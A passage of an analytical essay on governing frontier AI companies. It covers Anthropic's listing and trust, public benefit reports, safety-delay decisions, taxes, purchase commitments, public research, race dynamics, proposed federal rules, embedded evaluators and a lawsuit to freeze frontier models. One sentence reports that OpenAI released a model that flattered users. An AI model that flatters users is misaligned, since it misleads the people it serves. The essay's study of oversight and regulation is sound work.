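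Outsiders would struggle to hold the trustees to the trust agreement. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, found that shareholders who want to enforce it need at least 10% of the relevant votes, which they must have held for a year and must keep throughout the lawsuit. The founders' share does not count towards the total. Class A makes up at most about two-thirds of a company that investors valued at around $1.5 trillion, so 10% of Class A could cost as much as $100 billion. Shareholders need only $2 million in shares to sue the directors over their duty as directors of a PBC. Anthropic, the trustees and the founders' company can also enforce the trust agreement, but it is meant to keep these same parties in balance. No public official has obtained powers over Anthropic like those the attorneys general have over OpenAI.

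The founders and the trust can obstruct each other, employees can leave, and governments can regulate the company, so the claim that "no one can check them" is still too strong. The criticism is more convincing about members of the public, who cannot make either group act.

### Disclosure, and how to measure benefit

Gadinis thinks the incentive to be open could be as powerful as the other mechanisms in Anthropic's structure. Investors and journalists keep asking a listed company questions. Outsiders had requested the trust agreement for years, for example, and loops was still asking for it on 7 October. Anthropic filed it with its prospectus 19 days later, and the public learned more about the trust from the listing than it had from the trust in three years.

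However, securities law mainly requires companies to disclose what matters to investors, so a company might not have to disclose a danger to the public that is unlikely to lead to a lawsuit or lose customers. Disclosure also works by letting people act on what they learn, but shareholders who dislike what they learn about Anthropic can sell their shares and cannot outvote the founders.

Deciding what counts as benefit is also difficult. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell, told Ortutay that people immersed in Silicon Valley may sincerely believe that whatever they do is good for humanity, and may not ask the right questions about how to measure it. Profit is measured in money, but a mission to benefit humanity could justify either releasing a model early, because it might help cure diseases, or holding it back.

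Anthropic has tried to be more specific. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) judges the company's progress towards five goals:

- The technical problems of AI safety are solved.
- AI safety is a universal practice backed by law.
- AI strengthens democracy and global stability.
- AI expands prosperity and human flourishing.
- Everyone shares in AI's benefits.

The company plans to publish such a report every year, which is more than Delaware requires, and the first one ends with comments from the trust. According to that report, for example, people using Claude found more than 33,000 serious security flaws in widely used software. It also describes dashboards that Claude built from clinic records in Burkina Faso, which showed that only 1,762 of more than 6,000 women who came for prenatal care had given birth with a health worker present.

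These benefits are real, but a successful product would produce them under any ownership. Anthropic earns money when people use Claude to find security flaws, so the figure cannot show what the company does when its interests conflict with the public's. Anthropic also chose the goals and examples itself. A more informative report would list the decisions in which the company gave up revenue and estimate how much.

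### What would count as a test

At the listing, Dario Amodei said that "an obsession with safety and public benefit" had been part of Anthropic from the start (NPR, *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, 2026). Sharma describes a situation that would test this commitment. A new model is nearly ready, customers are waiting, and the company has already reserved the computing power. The safety team asks for more testing, but a delay would make Anthropic miss its quarterly revenue target.

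Under Anthropic's safety policy, the chief executive and a second official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment and the resulting plans are adequate. But if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' AI is already creating similar risks, both the board and the trust must approve the assessment. This gives the trust a direct say when competition is pushing the company to take more risk. Otherwise the trust exerts its influence through the directors, and Frazier found nothing in the prospectus that explicitly requires management to defer to the board on a release.

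Anthropic could afford the 90-day delay. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz. If the delay cost it a quarter of that, the loss would be about $4 billion, or less than 4% of what it had just raised. Shareholders also could not remove the founders. A company with that much cash and protection has few excuses for releasing a model that its own staff consider unsafe.

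A delay would be persuasive evidence only if outsiders could tell why it happened. Companies often postpone products that do not work properly, and they have a reason to present those delays as safety measures. Sharma therefore recommends that companies decide in advance who can order a pause, what evidence triggers it and what has to change before work resumes. Anyone who overrides a pause should have to record the reasons before the release. He also suggests that finance chiefs work out the cost of a 90-day delay before the board approves a launch. If Anthropic published such records, even some time later, the public could compare how it acted in good and bad quarters.

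Some signs would be visible sooner. The trust could nominate a seventh director known for independence, and the committee's answer would show how the founders use their veto. The trustees could criticise a decision in the next public benefit report. They could also replace one of their three directors over safety, which they are not known to have done. Years without a public objection would be harder to interpret, because the trustees may have nothing to object to, may settle disagreements in private, or may be too weak to try.

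### OpenAI's listing plans

OpenAI was still unlisted in early December 2026. Fortune's *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first* (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had filed confidentially before OpenAI, which lets a regulator review a draft prospectus before the public sees it. Axios expected at the time that OpenAI would probably publish its own prospectus before Anthropic set a price, so that investors could compare the two. OpenAI apparently did not, although it reportedly still plans to list in 2027 or sooner.

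OpenAI would have to explain in a prospectus how much power its nonprofit will keep after the listing. Investors paid a record sum for Anthropic shares that do not let them decide a vote, which makes it harder to argue that investors would refuse to buy without control.

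## Taxes, regulation and public funding as alternatives, 2009 to 2026

A company's charter does not change what advertisers pay, what poor patients can afford or what rivals do, so many economists think its legal form matters less than the prices and rules it faces. Friedman assumed something similar when he told executives to seek profit within the rules of the game, which leaves someone else to write good rules. The history of technology gives this view some support. AT&T licensed its patents for free only after the government sued it, and OpenAI released a model that flattered users while a nonprofit controlled the company.

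Each outside tool suits a different fault and requires officials to know something different:

| Fault | Tool | What officials need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to other people | A tax equal to the harm | How large the harm is |
| Nobody will pay for a useful product | A promise to buy it | How to describe the product, and what it is worth |
| Nobody will pay for useful research | Public funding | Which questions and people to support |
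| Rivals take business from any company that holds back | A rule for all of them | Which precautions work |

### Taxing the harm

The British economist Arthur Pigou set out the case for such taxes in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). Suppose a factory emits three tonnes of smoke, and each tonne does $30 of damage to the neighbours. Removing the first tonne would cost the factory $10, the second $25 and the third $60. The factory removes none without a tax, but if it is taxed $30 a tonne, it removes two tonnes and pays the tax on the third. This prevents $60 of damage for $35 in removal costs. An order to remove all the smoke would make the factory spend another $60 to prevent the last $30 of damage. Officials can set the tax without knowing what removal costs.

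Nobody can measure the harm of an hour on social media precisely enough to tax it, so reformers have proposed taxing advertising revenue instead. In 2019 the economist Paul Romer suggested a tax on revenue from targeted advertising, with higher rates for bigger companies, partly to push them towards subscriptions. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson went further in 2024 and proposed a 50% tax on a company's digital advertising revenue above $500 million a year.

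In the earlier example, someone who spent an hour a day on an app brought in 30 cents a day, or about $9 a month, from advertisements. If that person would pay $6 a month for a version without advertisements, the company earns more by selling the advertisements. A 50% tax on advertising revenue reduces the $9 to $4.50, which makes the subscription more profitable. But a company that keeps its advertisements still gains from every extra minute of use, though only half as much. The tax is also the same for an advertisement beside a useful map as for one in a feed that keeps teenagers awake, so it discourages the advertising business model whether or not a service is harmful. People who cannot afford subscriptions might also lose services they value.

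Maryland passed the first American tax of this kind in 2021. Its rates run from 2.5% to 10%, depending on a company's worldwide revenue, and the state hoped to raise up to $250 million a year. Even at 10%, the user in the example would bring in $8.10, so the company would have no reason to switch to subscriptions. A state judge struck the tax down in 2022, but Maryland's highest court threw out that ruling in 2023 because the companies should have gone to the state's Tax Court first. A separate clause barred companies from listing the tax as a charge on customers' bills, and a federal appeals court struck it down in 2025 on free speech grounds. The state was still collecting the tax then, and companies were still fighting it. Canada dropped its 3% tax on large digital companies in June 2025, the day before the first payments were due, because President Trump had broken off trade talks over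 it.

A tax may also fail to limit total damage if the activity keeps growing. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, point out that people tend to use more of a resource when technology makes it more efficient. They want to cap the resources AI uses and treat AI as a commons, which people manage together. They blame an economy built around endless growth, not just the companies in it. That diagnosis is too broad to test, but a cap has an advantage over a tax when limiting the total matters more than the cost of doing so.

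### Buying what companies would not make

Pneumococcal bacteria cause pneumonia and meningitis. American children began receiving a modern vaccine against them in 2000, but manufacturers had little reason to build factories to supply families who could not pay. In 2009 Italy, Britain, Canada, Russia, Norway and the Gates Foundation tried to change this with an advance purchase commitment. They promised $1.5 billion to companies that supplied a suitable vaccine to poor countries through Gavi, an international vaccine alliance.

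A company that joined had to offer a fixed number of doses a year for ten years, at no more than $3.50 each. In return, it received a share of the $1.5 billion as an extra $3.50 on its early doses. If its research failed, the donors owed it nothing. The target was 200 million doses a year, so a company that offered 30 million a year could receive 15% of the fund, or $225 million. That would cover the extra $3.50 on about 64 million doses, so the company would sell roughly the first fifth of its 300 million doses at $7 and the rest at $3.50 or less.

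GSK and Pfizer were the first suppliers, and the Serum Institute of India later offered a pneumococcal vaccine for about $2 a dose. The economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder reported in 2020 that the programme had reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. To estimate how much of this would have happened anyway, they compared the vaccine's spread with that of a rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment. At the rotavirus vaccine's pace, about 67 million fewer infants would have received the pneumococcal vaccine.

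The scheme is good evidence that a guaranteed payment can get factories built, although a comparison of two vaccines is not conclusive. It is much weaker evidence that such a payment can spur invention, because GSK and Pfizer had developed their vaccines for rich countries. Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity, complained that the donors were subsidising two companies that already earned billions from those markets.

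### A CERN for AI

Governments usually have to support basic research by funding the researchers, because nobody can describe the result years in advance, as a buyer can with a vaccine. Advocates of public AI research often take as their model CERN, the particle physics laboratory that twelve European countries founded near Geneva in 1954. Its members share the costs, its scientists publish what they find, and in 1993 it gave away the software behind the World Wide Web. A similar laboratory for AI could study safety or rare diseases without needing a customer, and employ experts able to check companies' claims.

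Few AI experts now work for the public. Chesterman (2025) notes in *Silicon Sovereigns* that research at publicly funded universities led to systems like ChatGPT, but by 2022 companies released all but three of the dozens of significant new models. About 70% of new AI PhDs go into industry, compared with 20% two decades ago. In 2021 the US government gave $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defence, and Google spent as much on DeepMind alone.

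Governments would find it very hard to catch up with AI companies. CERN costs well under $2 billion a year, a tiny fraction of what Anthropic alone plans to spend on computing. A public laboratory of that size could not compete, but it could provide what every company needs and none will pay for. DeepMind trained AlphaFold on protein structures from the Protein Data Bank, a free archive that scientists have been filling since 1971. Google deserves credit for AlphaFold, but it would have had little data to train on if the public had not paid for most of those structures.

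### When rivals punish restraint

Neither taxes nor subsidies deal directly with a race between companies. Imagine that two AI companies each have a new model and can either test it for another three months or release it now. One company's profit, in billions of dollars, depends on what both of them do:

| | Rival tests | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests | 10 | 4 |
| Company releases now | 13 | 8 |

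Each company earns more by releasing now, whatever its rival does, so both release and earn 8 each. The board of a public benefit corporation may choose to test and accept 4, but the public would still be exposed to the rival's untested model. A law that made both companies test would protect the public and raise each company's earnings from 8 to 10. The Meta settlement is meant to solve the same problem by rewarding states that bind Meta's rivals.

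A law is also better than making a company pay damages afterward when the possible harm is rare and enormous. Suppose a release has a one in 1,000 chance of doing $10 trillion of damage, which makes the average harm $10 billion. A company worth $1.5 trillion can lose at most $1.5 trillion, so its own average loss is only $1.5 billion. It would therefore skip testing that cost $3 billion, even if the testing removed the danger. Insurance may not cover the rest, since Anthropic warned in its amended prospectus that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

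Anthropic's chief executive used a similar argument about competition on 30 November, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a federal law for the most advanced AI. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes him as saying that "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public. His law would have five parts:

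- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block a release or further training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- Companies would have to wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.
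- The government would moderate how fast AI advances across the industry.

VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, put the proposed wait at 60 to 90 days. Anthropic itself waits 14 days, though it also delayed training its next model from November to January. This difference is what we would expect from the table above, because a longer wait harms a company less when its rivals have to wait too. It also shows that the public can expect little from one company's restraint, even when that company's chief executive thinks more is needed.

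### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI both adopted one of the five ideas without being legally required to. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had access similar to its employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can insist on narrow redactions. A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

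Such people might have objected to the tests that led to last summer's attack on Hugging Face, because their jobs would not have depended on OpenAI's next release. But the companies chose their own evaluators, agreed the terms with them, and have apparently given none of them the power to stop a release. A legal right of access would matter most at a company unwilling to invite evaluators.

### Two charges of capture

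David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Amodei of attempting regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules that should restrain it. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that audits and assessments are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". If the rules cost $20 million a year, Anthropic would spend about 0.03% of its revenue on compliance, at its third-quarter rate, while a start-up with revenue of $50 million would spend 40%. Sacks also thinks that the fear of AI "is becoming a panic" and that safety is up to developers, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

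Lawmakers can solve much of the cost problem by exempting small companies. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, puts its heaviest duties on developers with revenue above $500 million, and Amodei's principles also concern frontier models. Exemptions carry a risk, however, because anyone can download some of the smaller models and remove their safeguards.

Critics who want strict rules suspect the opposite, that companies propose weak laws to prevent strong ones. Their best evidence is a draft bill that Anthropic gave to a few congressional offices and that Politico published in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.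 AI companies could pay their own evaluators, as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, describes further obstacles. Evaluators could certify themselves, so they might compete to offer the least troublesome audit. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before blocking a model, and the court would have to consider the harm of blocking it but not the harm of allowing it. The bill would also override state laws on frontier AI and prevent the department from setting stricter standards later.

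Anthropic had some reason to want a judge involved, because the Defense Department had punished it that February for refusing to drop its limits on weapons and surveillance. A government that can block models could use that power for revenge. But this risk does not explain why evaluators should certify themselves. In a statement included in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the draft left out some things the company wanted, partly because its ideas about pacing were so new. He also promised to revise the part that overrides state laws.

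Amodei's November principles are considerably stronger than the draft and include licensed testers and a government power to block models through an administrative process. But they are only principles, and whether a law works depends on details like those in the draft. Noah (2026) sensibly concludes in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* that governments should regulate AI without leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

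Congress had passed nothing by early December. The leading labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, but it had no real enforcement. Democrats take control of both houses in January and have promised a bill, which Trump could veto.

### Asking a court to stop the race

On 12 November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco rather than wait for Congress. Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

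California's Unfair Competition Law lets courts stop business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. The plaintiffs name five such practices, including developing superintelligence and self-improving AI. Their evidence includes the hacking incidents of 2026 and the companies' own warnings, such as Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI will go "really, really badly". In his November essay, Amodei argues that the chance of disaster is not fixed, because developers' choices change it.

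The plaintiffs may struggle to show that they can sue. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under this law have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice. The California Supreme Court helped groups like these in 2023 by ruling that an organisation can count staff time spent responding to a practice as a loss. The judge would still have to decide whether building a whole class of technology is unfair, a question that legislators are much better placed to answer. If the plaintiffs won partly because of executives' warnings, other executives might stop giving warnings.

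No company had responded and no court had ruled by 13 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). The court had apparently still not ruled in early December.

States are using similar laws for narrower aims. Florida sued OpenAI in June over ChatGPT's safety, under a ban on unfair trade practices (Associated Press, 2026). Connecticut passed a law in May that protects whistleblowers at frontier AI companies and sets rules for AI companions. The state enforces it through its unfair trade practices act, according to Faegre Drinker's *Connecticut's AI Responsibility Act Brings New Rules for Developers and Businesses* (2026). Courts can apply such rules without deciding whether advanced AI should exist.

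### What governments miss

Regulators usually know less than the companies they supervise. Chesterman recalls a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. A new technology is easy to control early on, when nobody knows what harm it will do, but difficult and expensive to control once the harm is clear. Leaded petrol is a good example, since officials had little evidence against it in 1925 and faced a huge industry by 1973. AI may leave regulators even less time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree.

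Public bodies neglect useful work too, as the US government did when it left research on leaded petrol to the industry. A government may skip such work when the people who would benefit cannot vote, much as a company skips it when customers will not pay. Voters in rich countries gain little from vaccinating children elsewhere, so politicians can cut vaccination programmes at little political risk. In June 2025 the US health secretary announced that the country would stop funding Gavi, the vaccine alliance.

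Outside rules can still be useful despite these failures, but the failures affect which tools are worth choosing. An advance purchase commitment needs one agreement, and the money is hard to withdraw afterward. Evaluators with a right of access can learn what a regulator would otherwise have to guess. A detailed list of safety measures written into law would probably go out of date fastest.

### Do companies' own reforms help or delay the law?

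Amodei thinks good behaviour spreads between companies. When someone takes a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Lawmakers can also copy voluntary practices. The leading AI companies had published safety frameworks before SB 53 required large developers to do so.

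But promises can also take pressure off lawmakers, as Bebchuk and Tallarita suspected of the Business Roundtable's statement. In experiments published in 2019, Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz told voters, environmental activists and government officials about companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Even modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. The White House accord is a promise of this kind, since the leading labs signed it together.

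The labs' later calls for legislation might offset that effect, but Public Citizen doubts their sincerity. In *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI ‘Warning’ Letter*, it accuses AI companies of warning about cyberattacks while fighting to weaken or block safeguards. Because directors also supervise lobbying, a board with a duty to the public could tell its lobbyists to support a rule that would cost the company money. Anthropic already had such a board, and a trust to elect part of it, when its staff circulated the October draft.
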